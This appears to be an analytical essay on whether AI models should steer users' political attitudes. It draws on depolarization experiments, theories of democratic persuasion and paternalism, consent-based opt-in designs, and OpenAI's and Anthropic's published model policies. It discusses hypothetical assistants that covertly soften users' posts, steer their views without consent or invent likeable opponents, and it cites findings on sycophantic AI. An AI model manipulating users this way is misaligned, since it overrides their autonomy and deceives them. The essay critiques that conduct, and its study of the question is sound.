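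The largest test came from Voelkel, Stagnaro, Chu and colleagues (2024), in *Megastudy testing 25 treatments to reduce antidemocratic attitudes and partisan animosity*. A megastudy compares many treatments in a single experiment, using the same measures and kind of participants. The researchers chose the 25 treatments from 252 proposed by academics and practitioners, with the help of 29 experts. Most treatments were short videos, readings or exercises. The researchers randomly assigned 32,059 Democrats and Republicans to one of the treatments or to a control condition. They measured partisan animosity, also called affective polarization, partly by asking participants to divide 50 cents with a stranger from the other party.

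| Outcome, on a scale from 0 to 100 | Average in the control group | Treatments that reduced it | Largest reduction, in points | Share of the effect left after two weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partisan animosity | 68.1 | 23 of 25 | 10.5 | 32% |
| Support for undemocratic practices | 26.5 | 6 of 25 | 5.8 | 7% |
| Support for partisan violence | 10.8 | 5 of 25 | 2.8 | 53% |

The last column comes from a follow-up survey of 8,644 people that covered only some of the treatments. The average treatment reduced animosity by 5.0 points, which the researchers equate to about eight years of its recent growth.

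Across treatments, the effect on animosity only weakly predicted the effect on support for undemocratic practices (a correlation of 0.25) and did not predict the effect on support for violence (−0.02). Experts the researchers surveyed had expected correlations of about 0.5 for both.

Three treatments that reduced animosity also increased support for undemocratic practices. In one, participants wrote about someone from the other party whom they liked and respected, which resembles how the softening assistant brings up likeable supporters of the policy. Other treatments that featured sympathetic opponents didn't have this side effect, so the result doesn't show that likeable examples are generally dangerous. But a developer that measured only warmth would have counted all three harmful treatments as successes.

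Another treatment showed participants footage of unrest and repression in countries where democracy had broken down, followed by scenes from the 2021 attack on the US Capitol. It reduced support for undemocratic practices by 4.7 points but increased support for partisan violence by 2.3 points. The most conservative Republicans accounted for that increase.

Some evidence still supports the defenders. In the megastudy, treated participants gave strangers from the other party an average of 2.2 cents more than the control group, which gave 17.6 cents. Twelve treatments made people more comfortable with close contact across party lines. Treatments that reduced animosity also tended to make people less willing to vote for undemocratic candidates from their own party, which fits poorly with the 2022 result. *Does affective polarization contribute to democratic backsliding in America*, a review of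 the research, finds little evidence of a direct link between the two but concludes that affective polarization has probably made democracy work less well. It recommends treating the causes of polarization rather than its behavioural symptoms.

The United States may also be unusual. In the University of Bergen's *Is political polarization dangerous*, Berntzen warns that treating the country as a standard model can mislead. He was one of the researchers behind a survey experiment in nine democracies. Participants listed things they had in common with supporters of the party they liked least. Support for some democratic rights rose in several countries, but the exercise had little effect on such attitudes in the United States.

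The third-party argument is therefore strongest for everyday treatment of opponents, such as whether people will befriend them or deal with them fairly. It is weak for violence, which would be the best reason to override a user's wishes. A developer who wanted to protect people would also choose a different target from the softening assistant's, measuring support for violence and for undemocratic practices directly. The treatment that most reduced support for undemocratic practices asked participants how many of their opponents supported such practices, then showed them survey results in which few did. An assistant could do that openly, in a note like the informing assistant's.

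### Democratic states already promote civic virtue

Public schools teach children to respect fellow citizens who disagree with them, and governments use holidays and monuments to honour people who fought for equality. Few liberals object to all of this. Defenders of steering can ask why an assistant may not promote the same values.

Corey Brettschneider's *When the State Speaks, What Should It Say?* (2012) distinguishes the state's power to coerce from its power to express. Brettschneider argues that the state should protect people's right to voice hateful views, but should also answer those views and try to persuade citizens that everyone is free and equal. He calls this "democratic persuasion". *The Limits of Democratic Persuasion* (Fox, 2016) sets out Brettschneider's reasons. A state is less legitimate, and may become unstable, when many citizens reject its basic values. Widespread discrimination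 can also make equal status meaningless in daily life. And a state that protects hateful speech without criticizing it may seem complicit.

Brettschneider argues that the state may challenge only beliefs that conflict with free and equal citizenship. The belief that members of other religions will go to hell is inegalitarian, but people can hold it and still accept those members as equal citizens, so the state may not challenge it. The state must also respect fundamental rights, which rules out threats of punishment, and it may not use subliminal methods that avoid reason altogether. It may use emotion and rhetoric if it is truthful and gives reasons.

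Fox thinks non-rational persuasion is more dangerous than this last permission suggests. In his view, people hold a value autonomously only if they endorse it because of the reasons for it. A state that uses stirring music to make citizens care about equality may succeed, but it takes away an opportunity for them to work out why equality matters. Fox also doubts that the state has the authority to do this. A financial expert may advise people on where to invest, but wouldn't play the national anthem to persuade them. Finally, he worries that values acquired this way are fragile, because people can't defend them once the effect of the rhetoric fades.

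The megastudy gives this last claim only limited support. Its effects did fade, but the effects on support for undemocratic practices almost disappeared within two weeks, even though the most effective treatment had given people facts. Attitudes based on reasons may not last as long as Fox expects, at least when people see those reasons only once, in a survey.

Fox still wants to keep democratic persuasion, but adds that the state should use emotion and rhetoric only to make citizens aware of relevant considerations they might otherwise miss. He imagines a documentary about Ireland's Magdalene Laundries, where tens of thousands of women were confined and made to work without pay. The documentary may use music to draw viewers' attention to an especially important piece of testimony, but not simply to make them feel what the director wants.

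Fox admits that the same music could pass or fail this test depending on the director's intention. With an assistant, the measure used in training gives some evidence of the developer's intention. If the developer rewards any reply that lowers hostility, whether or not the user has considered anything new, the assistant fails Fox's test. An assistant could pass if it vividly described the threats an official had received so that the user would take them into account.

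Even if states are justified in using democratic persuasion, a company would have to show that it may do the same. Citizens can vote a government out, and they can often see that a monument or an official apology comes from the state, but most users have no vote on how an assistant is trained. Secrecy also defeats part of Brettschneider's purpose, because a state avoids complicity by publicly rejecting hateful views, which a developer doesn't do when it quietly softens a post.

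A company might instead claim the role of a citizen. Brettschneider thinks individuals also have a duty to promote democratic values when they talk with fellow citizens, and a company could say it is doing its share. But a citizen who does this speaks openly and can reach only a limited number of people. Fox wants limits on the state partly because it can speak much louder than anyone else, and this reason would also apply to a company whose assistant talks to millions of people.

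Brettschneider's limit on content is a further difficulty for the softening assistant. Someone can think the immigration policy a disgrace, and even call its supporters liars, without denying that they are equal citizens. His theory would not justify steering that user. It might support an assistant that openly disagreed with a user who wanted naturalized citizens to lose the vote, but that is a much narrower task than making partisans like one another.

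### Controlling information can improve judgment

In a 1991 article on communication in law and society, the philosopher Alvin Goldman argued that epistemic paternalism is sometimes justified. In his best-known example, judges may keep some relevant evidence from a jury, such as a defendant's earlier crimes, because jurors might give it too much weight. The jurors don't get to decide whether they could weigh it properly. If excluding the evidence works as intended, they reach more accurate verdicts.

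Goldman argues that whether such control is acceptable depends on who exercises it, who the audience is, how the controller selects what the audience receives, and what other channels the audience has. Courts do fairly well on who exercises control and how they select evidence. Judges are trained, they follow published rules, lawyers for both sides can argue about an exclusion, and a higher court can review it. A developer that steers in secret has none of these checks. Users have other channels, such as reading the bill or asking someone else, but they may not think to use them if they don't know the assistant is selecting information for them.

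Ahlstrom-Vij gives two conditions for epistemic paternalism to be justified, separate from his definition of it. First, the reasons for expecting better beliefs must not conflict with other reasons, such as moral ones. Second, the available evidence must make it highly likely that the interference will improve some people's beliefs and worsen nobody's. He puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to interfere.

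An unrequested note about what the other party's supporters believe could meet these conditions. The megastudy relied on survey data showing that people greatly overestimated their opponents' support for undemocratic actions, so an accurate figure would correct many users' beliefs and should rarely make anyone's less accurate. The note takes a few seconds to read, and it raises few moral objections if it is accurate and the assistant treats both parties' supporters the same way.

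The softening assistant doesn't meet these conditions. It also calms users who have understood the immigration policy correctly, so it may well leave some people with worse beliefs.

An obvious objection is that developers are biased too. Ahlstrom-Vij's case for interference rests partly on the fact that people are overconfident and can't be relied on to correct their own errors, which is also true of people who work at AI companies. He can answer that this is why interference needs evidence and why the person interfered with doesn't have to supply it. But this answer works only if someone other than the developer examines the evidence, as an appeal court can review a judge's ruling.

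### Building AI for human flourishing

Researchers from institutions including the University of Oxford, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic have made a broader case for assistants that try to do people good. *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026) argues that work on AI alignment has concentrated on preventing harm, much as twentieth-century psychology concentrated on mental illness until positive psychologists began to study well-being. A safe assistant may still flatter its users or waste their time. Positive alignment would mean building AI that remains safe and also actively supports human and ecological flourishing. The paper includes health, purpose, character and close relationships in flourishing.

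If tolerance is part of good character, or if political hatred damages friendships, an assistant that supports flourishing has a reason to reduce that hatred. This could be a powerful argument for steering, and it wouldn't require the developer to show that steering prevents violence.

But Laukkonen and colleagues themselves raise the problem of paternalism. They warn against systems that have hidden normative beliefs, push users toward a limited set of values and present this as benevolent. They distinguish "consented guidance", where users authorise a system to help them act on their higher-order goals, from "technocratic imposition", where someone else sets or enforces those goals. On this view, users and communities should decide the system's goals, and some may want one that only follows instructions. By this standard, the softening assistant is an imposition, while a depolarization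 mode that users turn on could be guidance.

This solution is hard to reconcile with the third-party argument, because the people most likely to harm their opponents may be the least likely to choose an assistant that encourages tolerance. To protect others, a developer would have to steer people who had refused it, and Laukkonen and colleagues give little support for doing that. Letting communities choose creates another problem, because some members may disagree with the choice. For example, a university could turn on a tolerance setting for all its students, and some of them might object.

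### Tolerance and moderation are different aims

Each of these arguments assumes that the developer is steering users toward something good. The case that tolerance is good is fairly strong. Tolerance concerns how people treat one another, and citizens who disagree about immigration can all benefit from being allowed to say what they think. Moderation, however, is a position on an issue, and it may be the wrong one. The right number of immigrants to admit depends on the effects on everyone concerned and on what people owe one another, and it doesn't have to lie between the two parties' proposals.

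Defenders of steering users toward moderation can argue that people with extreme views are often overconfident and that legislators can pass little without compromise. Both points have some force. But overconfidence is a reason to check one's evidence, which may lead toward the centre or away from it, and some positions once considered extreme, such as the abolition of slavery, were right. A citizen can also accept a compromise in a legislature without believing that it is the best policy.

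Developers may nonetheless be tempted to move from reducing hostility between people to changing their policy views. In *Beyond Observational Relationships*, Gidron, Adams and colleagues (2025) report evidence from an experiment in ten countries that policy disputes cause affective polarization. If disagreement about immigration makes people dislike each other, an assistant could make them friendlier by making them agree. A developer that rewarded an assistant only for increasing warmth might therefore change users' policy views without intending to.

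Martin Luther King Jr. gave the classic criticism of moderation in his *Letter from Birmingham Jail* (1963). He was answering white clergymen who had called the city's civil rights demonstrations unwise and untimely. He wrote that he was gravely disappointed with the white moderate, who was "more devoted to 'order' than to justice". These moderates said they agreed with his goal but couldn't accept his methods, and they kept advising Black Americans to wait. King called this attitude paternalistic because it assumed that one person could set the timetable for another's freedom.

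An assistant trained to moderate its users in 1963 might have helped the clergymen with their statement and suggested that King tone down his reply. It could have done this without defending segregation, by praising gradual change, recommending patience and treating the demonstrators' demands as one end of a range of opinion. King said that nonviolent protest deliberately creates tension to make a community that has refused to negotiate face the issue. A developer measuring hostility could easily mistake that tension for a failure.

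Defenders of tolerance can reply that King also supported it. He rejected violence and urged his followers to love their opponents while breaking unjust laws and demanding immediate change. He tolerated segregationists as people without moderating his opposition to segregation. His letter is therefore a strong objection to steering people's positions toward the centre, but a much weaker objection to encouraging them to respect their opponents' rights.

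In *Repressive Tolerance* (1965), Herbert Marcuse argued that in an unequal society, tolerating all views protects those who already have power, because their views have shaped what people take for granted. Giving both sides equal time doesn't undo that advantage. Marcuse also thought neutral presentation could distort. A newscaster who reports the murder of civil rights workers in the tone of a weather forecast, he wrote, is "calm where one should be enraged". A user who has read about abuses under the immigration policy could make the same complaint about the softening assistant's draft.

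Marcuse's remedy was to withdraw tolerance from movements on the right and extend it to movements on the left. Someone would have to decide which movements deserve to be heard, and a company would be a poor choice. The remedy would also involve far more steering than the softening assistant does. And Marcuse overlooks how much weak groups need toleration, as Mill's religious minorities did. But his diagnosis can still be right. Asking everyone to be calmer is hardest on the people with the most to be angry about, even when the assistant applies the same rule to both parties.

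The political theorist Chantal Mouffe thinks democracy needs conflict. In *The Democratic Paradox* (2000), she distinguishes an enemy, whom one wants to destroy, from an adversary, someone "whose right to defend those ideas we do not put into question". She argues that politics should turn enemies into adversaries without trying to end the conflict. If the main parties converge on the centre, she thinks, citizens lose a real choice, and some will turn to movements built on ethnic or religious hostility. On her view, an assistant that moved millions of users toward moderate positions could eventually produce the hatred its developer wanted to prevent.

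Defenders of moderation can answer that Mouffe's prediction is uncertain, since movements of that kind have also grown where the main parties were far apart. They can also argue that adversaries in a passionate conflict may come to despise each other and then stop respecting each other's rights. The American experiments give this second point little support, because changing how much people disliked their opponents had small or inconsistent effects on their respect for democratic rules.

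Defenders of steering can use Mouffe's distinction to choose a target that is easier to justify than warmth or moderation. An assistant that aimed to turn enemies into adversaries would not try to reduce the user's anger at the immigration policy or ask the user to like the people who support it. It would intervene if the post demanded that those supporters lose the right to publish or vote. But a developer that pursued this target without telling users would still be steering them without their agreement.

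## The case for steering only users who ask for it

Supporters of opt-in features can agree that the softening assistant wrongs its users, but they think it does so because the users haven't consented. Suppose the user who wrote the immigration post no longer speaks with a brother who supports the policy, and regrets it. The user finds the depolarization mode in the assistant's settings, reads what it does and turns it on. The assistant still steers the user, but in a direction the user has chosen.

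Consent answers much of the paternalism objection. A friend who hides a smoker's cigarettes at the smoker's request is carrying out the smoker's own plan, unlike the person in Shiffrin's example. The developer of an opt-in mode is in a similar position to this friend. Users who opt in also know about the influence, though an assistant could still mislead them.

The civic objection is harder to answer, because the people harmed by a bad policy never agreed that its opponents should calm down. But they could make the same complaint about a citizen who stops reading the news, and nobody needs permission to do that. If a million people each decide to be less angry, they have used their own judgment as citizens, which users can't do when an assistant softens their anger without being asked.

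### Wants about one's wants

Wanting to be less angry is a second-order desire, which is a desire about which first-order desires to have. First-order desires include wanting to smoke or to post an insult. Frankfurt (1971), in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*, made second-order desires central to what a person is. When someone wants a particular desire to be the one that moves them to act, Frankfurt calls this a second-order volition. MIT OpenCourseWare's lecture notes *Frankfurt II* illustrate the idea with two drug addicts. One wants not to want the drug, but the craving is too strong. The other, whom Frankfurt calls a "wanton", may have conflicting desires but doesn't care which one leads to action.

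Users who write the same furious post can feel differently about their anger. One dislikes being so angry and would rather act on affection for a brother. Another has never considered whether to be angry. A third, who is campaigning against an unjust law, may think that any decent person should be angry. An assistant that softens posts by default treats all three alike, while an opt-in mode helps the user who regrets the anger and leaves the campaigner alone.

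Critics ask why a desire about one's own desires should represent the whole person. The user may want to be calmer only because friends keep calling them unreasonable, and may wish they cared less about what those friends think. Such desires could continue without end, each about the one before. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Personal Autonomy*, Frankfurt first answered this worry by appealing to a person's "decisive commitments" and later to their satisfaction with their motives, meaning that they feel no restlessness or resistance when those motives move them. Fiona Whittingham, in a philosophy thesis at University College London, criticises accounts of autonomy that put one privileged part of the self in control.

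Her criticism matters here because the user may be angry about a real injustice, which the wish for family peace doesn't address. A developer therefore shouldn't treat the wish as the user's true self and the anger as foreign to it. But the developer doesn't have to decide which is the true self, because the user has considered both and made a request, and people ordinarily help each other on that basis.

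### Ulysses and the later self

A user who asks to be steered while calm may regret it later when angry. Philosophers and economists discuss this problem through the story of Ulysses. In the *Odyssey*, the Sirens' singing lures sailors to their deaths, and Ulysses wants to hear it and live. He plugs his crew's ears with wax and has them tie him to the mast, with orders to tighten the ropes if he begs for release. Jon Elster's lesson in *Ulysses Revisited* is that people sometimes benefit from having fewer options. In *Ulysses Unbound*, Pelc (2026) asks his students the harder question of how the shipmates know which Ulysses to trust.

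The economist Thomas Schelling argued in *Ethics, Law, and the Exercise of Self-Command* (1982) that in familiar cases helpers feel obliged to the earlier self who asked for help. For example, a host who keeps a drunk guest's car keys will have to explain himself the next day to the sober guest, who made him promise to do it. Schelling included anger and patriotism among the passing moods that raise certain values to "absolute domination", which seems to describe the state of a partisan user writing to an AI assistant late at night.

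He also warned that the helper isn't impartial. He was always awake when he wrote about getting out of bed, so the self that wanted to stay there had no say. And he preferred people around him to keep their tempers. A developer who wants calmer users has a similar interest in siding with the calm self.

*Binding the Self* (2023), an article in *Ethics*, proposes a test. People have the authority to make such an arrangement only insofar as their earlier decision expresses the values they still hold better than their later one does. Suppose that on Tuesday the brother sends a tasteless joke about immigrants, and the user orders the mode to stop. The user still loves the brother, so Sunday's request may express the user's values better. Suppose instead that on Tuesday officials enforcing the policy detain the user's neighbours, and the user gives the same order because the anger now seems right.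 The user's values haven't changed here either, but Tuesday's decision expresses them better.

The assistant receives the same command in both cases and may know nothing about the joke or the neighbours. The Sirens would have killed Ulysses whatever he learned while listening, but political news can give a user good reason to be angry, so the case for holding users to an earlier request is much weaker than the case for leaving Ulysses tied up.

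### What valid consent requires

Consent justifies influence only if it is informed, voluntary, specific, and revocable at any time. The user must know the direction and method of the influence and be able to refuse it without losing anything they need. They must also consent to this influence in particular, not just as part of a general agreement. Developers could claim consent under at least four arrangements, which meet these conditions to different degrees.

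| Arrangement | Informed | Voluntary | Specific | Revocable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terms of service | Rarely, since few people read them | Weakly, if refusing means losing the assistant | No | Only by leaving |
| On by default, with an opt-out | Only for users who notice | Unclear, since users may do nothing | Possibly | Yes, for users who know about it |
| Forced choice at first use | Partly | Yes, if both answers are equally easy | Yes, if the question stands alone | Yes, if the setting is easy to find |
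| Opt-in feature | Yes, if the description is accurate | Yes, unless the assistant keeps promoting it | Yes | Yes |

A user who accepts the terms of service to get help with a cover letter hasn't decided anything about their feelings toward the opposing political party. An opt-out setting is better, but a developer can't infer approval from a user leaving the steering on. The default made a large difference in the organ donation experiment, and some of that difference must have come from people with no firm view.

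A forced choice does make each user decide, but it comes before they have seen what the mode does, perhaps between questions about language and notifications. The wording can also determine the answer, since few people would say no to "more respectful conversations". A neutral question after a month of use would avoid both problems and reach many people who never open the settings. A developer could reasonably prefer such a question to an opt-in feature that hardly anyone finds.

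An opt-in feature can also fail to protect users' autonomy. If the assistant recommends the feature after every angry post, some users will turn it on just to stop the recommendations. If a university turns it on for its students, they haven't opted in. Turning the feature off prevents further influence but doesn't restore the user's old attitude.

### What existing tools ask people to accept

Some of the best evidence that software can reduce hostility in everyday use comes from people who did not choose that effect. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, tested a browser extension that reordered people's feeds on X, formerly Twitter. *Science* published the study in 2025 as *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*.

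A language model checked political posts for eight features that the researchers took from the megastudy's outcomes. The features included dislike of the other party, support for partisan violence, opposition to bipartisan cooperation and biased evaluation of political facts. In one experiment, the extension moved posts with at least four of these features further down the feed. In a parallel experiment, it added more such posts. The 1,256 participants were Democrats and Republicans who used X during the 2024 presidential campaign. They used their normal feeds for three days, and then the extension changed the treatment groups' feeds for a week.

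Participants who saw fewer hostile posts rated the other party 2.1 degrees warmer than a control group did, on a scale from 0 to 100. Those who saw more rated it 2.5 degrees colder. The researchers compare each effect to roughly three years of change in American polarization. The 2.1-degree estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees. The researchers also took the final measurement only a day after the experiment ended. Participants who saw fewer hostile posts reported less anger while scrolling, by about 5 points out of 100, but not in the survey afterwards.

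All participants gave informed consent, could withdraw at any time and received $20 for finishing. But the researchers randomly assigned them to see more or less hostility, and told them only the essentials about the study's purpose so that expectations wouldn't affect their answers. Afterwards, 74.2% said they had noticed no impact on their experience. Chenyan Jia, one of the researchers, told Northeastern University's news service that users basically can't notice the reranking. Participants agreed to join a study, but they didn't choose to feel warmer toward their opponents, and some ended up feeling colder.

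The University of Washington's *Social media research tool can reduce polarization* (2025) suggests that users might one day control their own feeds in this way. They would then need to know much more than the participants did. A post that expresses dislike, distrust, social distance and a biased view of the facts has four of the eight features, even if it does not support violence or any undemocratic practice. A user who wanted to see fewer calls for violence might not agree to see fewer posts like this.

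Users of DepolarizingGPT, by contrast, can see its aim in its name. Rozado and McIntosh, who describe this political chatbot in *How artificial intelligence can be used to reduce polarization*, built it to give three answers to every prompt. They trained the left-wing answer on sources such as The Atlantic and The New Yorker, and the right-wing answer on sources such as National Review and City Journal. For the third answer, which is meant to depolarize, they used the political philosophy of the Institute for Cultural Evolution, which McIntosh cofounded and which tries to combine progressive, modernist and traditional values.

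It's less clear that people who choose to visit a depolarizing chatbot also want it to change their attitudes. McIntosh, in *Announcing an Update to DepolarizingGPT*, recommends it to people who want a balanced discussion, practice at debating or just some fun. It's also unclear which way users would be steered. According to the Hoover Institution, Rozado built the model to offer centrist answers, while he and McIntosh say that it tries to transcend centrism. A user could want to hate the other party less without wanting to adopt the centre's policies or one institute's philosophy. Showing left-wing and right-wing answers alongside the depolarizing one gives users some protection, because they can see what the depolarizing answer leaves out. Rozado and McIntosh offer no measurements of whether the chatbot depolarizes anyone.

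CONSIDER, a prototype from the University of Oxford, asks users to agree to have an argument. Hohnen-Ford, Chen and colleagues designed it for disputes such as abortion, war and immigration, where people's identities are at stake and there may be no principled middle ground (*Can Generative AI help people navigate Radical Moral Disagreements?*, 2026). Each session has five stages.

1. The user picks a topic from a list and narrows it to something concrete, such as whether a particular act in a war was justified.
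2. An AI agent asks what the user believes, why, and how strongly. It writes a summary, which the user confirms or corrects.
3. Another agent writes a profile of a realistic opponent, with values and commitments of its own, so that the opposing view doesn't drift toward what the user would like to hear.
4. A third agent argues from that profile and tries to find out whether the disagreement is about facts or values.
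5. Other models analyse the transcript. They list points of agreement and disagreement, and assess the user's "epistemic humility".

Hohnen-Ford and colleagues reject moderation as a goal. They point out that someone who moves from 7 to 4 on an immigration scale after a short chat may have reconsidered, or may be tired or deferring to the machine. They want users to understand their own values better, and they draw on Mill's argument that a person who never meets opposition holds even true beliefs as "dead dogma". Users of CONSIDER would therefore choose a process with no fixed result. The humility assessment fits this aim less well, since a user who gets low marks for being certain, even with good reasons, learns which attitude the designers favour.

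Nobody yet knows whether CONSIDER works. Sixteen experts evaluated a prototype and discussed its risks in February 2026, but there are no data on its effects. Hohnen-Ford and colleagues warn that opposition might entrench users' views, or that people might come to prefer arguing with a machine to arguing with each other, which is harder.

They also suggest that general assistants could switch into a similar mode when a user raises a contested moral topic, to reach people who would never look for such a tool. That would give up much of what makes CONSIDER easy to defend, because someone who wanted help drafting a text about immigration would get a debate instead. The assistant could keep the benefit by asking the user before it switches.

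### An opt-in depolarization mode, step by step

Before the user turns the mode on, the developer should say what the mode is meant to change and how. The description might read: "In this mode, the assistant tries to make you less hostile toward people who support other parties. It points out insults in your drafts, suggests other wording and tells you about people who disagree with you. It does not try to change your views on policy." The user could then add a goal in their own words, such as "I want to be able to talk to my brother again". That goal is narrower than the developer's, and the assistant should follow it.

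The developer also has to decide what to measure. The mode could occasionally ask how warmly the user feels toward the other party, as the feed study did. It could let the user skip the question and show them the results. It should also ask about policy views, because a shift in those would mean the mode wasn't working as promised. A higher warmth score doesn't prove the mode worked, for the reasons Hohnen-Ford and colleagues give about scales. For this user, whether the brothers are talking again is better evidence.

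When a user who has opted in asks for an angry post, the assistant should write it first and then comment, so that the user can tell the two apart. It might say, "You asked me to point out when a draft attacks people instead of the policy. The second paragraph does." This reminds the user of a decision they made themselves. One comment is enough, because repeated comments could make the user give in without being persuaded. The assistant has no reason to comment on unrelated requests, such as one for a recipe.

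Users should be able to turn the steering off at once with a single plain command, without being asked why. The assistant can't tell whether a user is angry about a joke or about detained neighbours, so it shouldn't overrule a user who cancels. Some users might still want to bind themselves in advance, as Ulysses did. They could choose to have the steering stay on for ten minutes after they cancel it. That would give a flash of temper time to pass, and the steering would still turn off for anyone who had changed their mind.

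The hardest design problem arises when the steering mode works. After six months, the user may approve of the mode because it has changed them. The result might have appalled them when they turned it on, for instance if they no longer cared about the policy at all. Their original consent gives weak support to further influence once their attitudes have changed, and any new consent may be a product of that influence.

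A reminder can reduce this problem. Every few months, the assistant could show the user's original goal, ask whether to continue, and end the mode if the user doesn't answer. It should show the goal in the user's own words, since Hohnen-Ford and colleagues worry that people may gradually adopt an AI system's vocabulary for their values. The assistant could also pause the mode for two weeks before asking. Much of the megastudy's effect on animosity had faded by then, so a pause might let the user decide under less influence, though months of use could have a more lasting effect than one short exercise.

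Reminders are annoying and may weaken the mode's effect. But the feed study suggests that most people won't notice this kind of influence on their own, and users can't easily revoke consent to something they have forgotten.

### Whether users want an assistant to challenge them

Some survey evidence suggests demand for such features. The Collective Intelligence Project's *How AI is Reshaping Our Realities* reports on two surveys of more than 2,000 people worldwide in total. It found that 77.4% agreed that AI systems should provide alternative viewpoints or corrections when users discuss inaccurate topics. Yet 37% named "validation and understanding" as a primary benefit of AI. While 44.5% said that AI made them more certain of their important beliefs, only 4.8% said it made them doubt those beliefs, compared with 13.9% for social media.

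Users who want an AI to challenge them may still prefer one that agrees with them in the moment. The United Nations University describes a Stanford study in which participants rated a sycophantic AI, which flattered and agreed with them, as higher in quality and more trustworthy than one that didn't. They also said they were more likely to use it again, and they rated both as equally objective. A developer who followed those ratings would build the sycophantic AI. People who want challenge in general but enjoy agreement in the moment resemble Schelling's smoker, who wants to keep himself from smoking later. An opt-in feature lets them choose in advance to be challenged.

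The survey doesn't show that people want a depolarization mode. The question was about inaccurate topics, and someone can welcome a correction about an immigration bill without wanting to like its supporters. People may also have been thinking about others' needs. In the same research, 30.1% wanted a human to review a friend's conversation with the AI and reach out if the friend was in crisis. For a crisis of their own, people preferred less intrusive responses, such as a referral to a hotline. Support for a design that challenges "users" therefore can't replace each user's own consent.

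### Who turns it on

The people who ask for help with their hostility may be the ones who need it least, since someone proud of despising the other party has no reason to turn the mode on. The feed study can't show how large this problem is, because it paid participants recruited from survey panels. It found no sign that the effect differed between parties, but that finding is little help in predicting who would use such a tool without being paid.

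How much it matters if the angriest partisans never hear of the mode depends on what the mode is for. It can still help the user who misses a brother and needs it by their own standards. But it's a poor way to protect officials from threats compared with an assistant that refuses to write threats.

If supporters of one party turned the mode on far more often than their opponents, that party might lose some of the anger that brings people to meetings and polling stations. Some users would reconsider using the mode if they knew this. The developer could publish how many supporters of each party use it, if it can find out without recording users' politics against their wishes.

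### What consent can't cover

People can agree to a way of forming beliefs more easily than to a particular belief. Suppose a user asks the assistant to make them believe that a policy's supporters are honest, and it describes only the honest ones. When the user remembers how they formed the belief, they have reason to doubt it, because the assistant would have produced it whether or not it was true. If the user had instead asked for evidence for and against the supporters' honesty, they could trust the result.

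The same difficulty affects issue polarization. A user can sensibly agree to hear the best arguments for a compromise on immigration, but not to end up favouring it, since that would settle the matter before they had heard anything. Warmth is different, because people can decide to become more patient or affectionate and then practise. Anger falls in between. It usually includes a belief that someone has done wrong, so a mode that reduces anger may have to change that belief or distract the user from it. The mode is easier to defend when it works on habits, such as insulting people or dwelling on old grievances, without trying to change the user's judgment of the policy.

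Consent can sometimes excuse concealment. Audiences at magic shows agree to it, as do patients in drug trials who don't know whether they have received the drug or a placebo. A user who turns on a steering mode could likewise agree that the assistant won't label every gentle phrase it chooses to influence them, if they know which way it steers their attitudes and can ask for a full account later.

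Steering with falsehoods would be much harder to defend, even if the user agreed to it. If the assistant may invent kind supporters of the policy, the user can't trust anything else it says about politics, or its answer when they ask whether the mode is off. The user's consent also doesn't cover other people, such as a friend who reads the finished post and believes an invented story in it.

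## The case for informing without aiming at attitudes

Most users will never turn on a depolarization mode, so a developer still has to decide how its assistant should treat them. Advocates of informing think the assistant may give these users facts, arguments and opposing views, and may point out their mistakes, but that nobody should set a target for what users come to believe about their fellow citizens or feel toward them.

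Informing without aiming at attitudes limits what the developer tries to achieve, but users' attitudes may still change. A user who opposes an immigration policy may calm down after reading the assistant's note on it, or may learn about a clause that makes them furious. The developer counts neither result as a success, and instead checks whether the note was accurate, covered the main arguments, and was as good as the one a supporter of the policy would have received.

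An assistant that informs without aiming at attitudes escapes much of the criticism of the softening assistant. Its developer doesn't need a low opinion of users' judgment and hasn't decided how angry citizens should be with their government. But the assistant also gives up any good that steering could have done. If two designs served users equally well and one was known to leave them less hostile, a strict advocate of informing couldn't choose it for that reason.

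### How OpenAI's rule changed

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, publishes the Model Spec, a document describing how it wants its models to behave. *Introducing the Model Spec* (2024) presented the first draft, which included the default rule "Don't try to change anyone's mind". The assistant was to inform users without trying to influence them, while making them feel heard and their opinions respected. If the facts contradicted a user, the assistant should still present them, but acknowledge that the user could believe whatever they wanted.

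In OpenAI's example, a user thinks the Earth is flat. In the ideal response, the assistant reports the scientific consensus that the Earth is roughly a sphere. When the user insists, it answers that everyone is entitled to their own beliefs and that it isn't there to persuade them. In the worse response, it declines to agree and calls the claim a misconception. The company asked for comments on this rule in particular, because it raised the question of how a model should avoid reinforcing misinformation.

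In February 2025, OpenAI replaced the rule with principles called "Seek the truth together". According to OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025), models should avoid steering users with an agenda and be willing to explore any topic from any perspective, but they should also clarify assumptions and give critical feedback when appropriate. An assistant following these principles could tell the user that the immigration post misdescribes the policy, and could aim to convince them.

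According to Maginative's *7 Key Takeaways from OpenAI's New Model Spec Update*, the new Model Spec also forbids steering users by selectively emphasizing or omitting perspectives. Companies building on OpenAI's models may not present an assistant as neutral while secretly promoting an agenda. A company that sold the softening assistant as an ordinary writing aid would probably break that rule.

OpenAI ranks its rules by how easily others can override them. The October 2025 edition of its *Model Spec* commits the company never to allow its models to be used for large-scale or targeted manipulation, for undermining human autonomy or for eroding participation in civic processes. Objectivity ranks lower. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, by the blogger thezvi, lists "Assume an objective point of view" among the February edition's user-level rules, which users or developers can override by explicit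 instruction. OpenAI thinks requiring an explicit instruction keeps the change visible. But when a company gives that instruction in a system prompt, its users may never see it, so they depend on the ban on false neutrality.

### Anthropic on users' epistemic autonomy

Anthropic, which makes the assistant Claude, sets out its intentions in *Claude's Constitution*. *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (Azar, 2026) reports that the constitution was released in January 2026 and that the company uses it directly in training.

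Anthropic wants Claude to protect users' "epistemic autonomy and rational agency". It asks Claude to offer balanced perspectives where relevant, be wary of promoting its own views, encourage independent thinking and respect people's right to reach conclusions through their own reasoning. Anthropic's reason, which resembles the civic objection, is that Claude talks with so many people that nudging them toward its views could affect society far more than if one person did the same.

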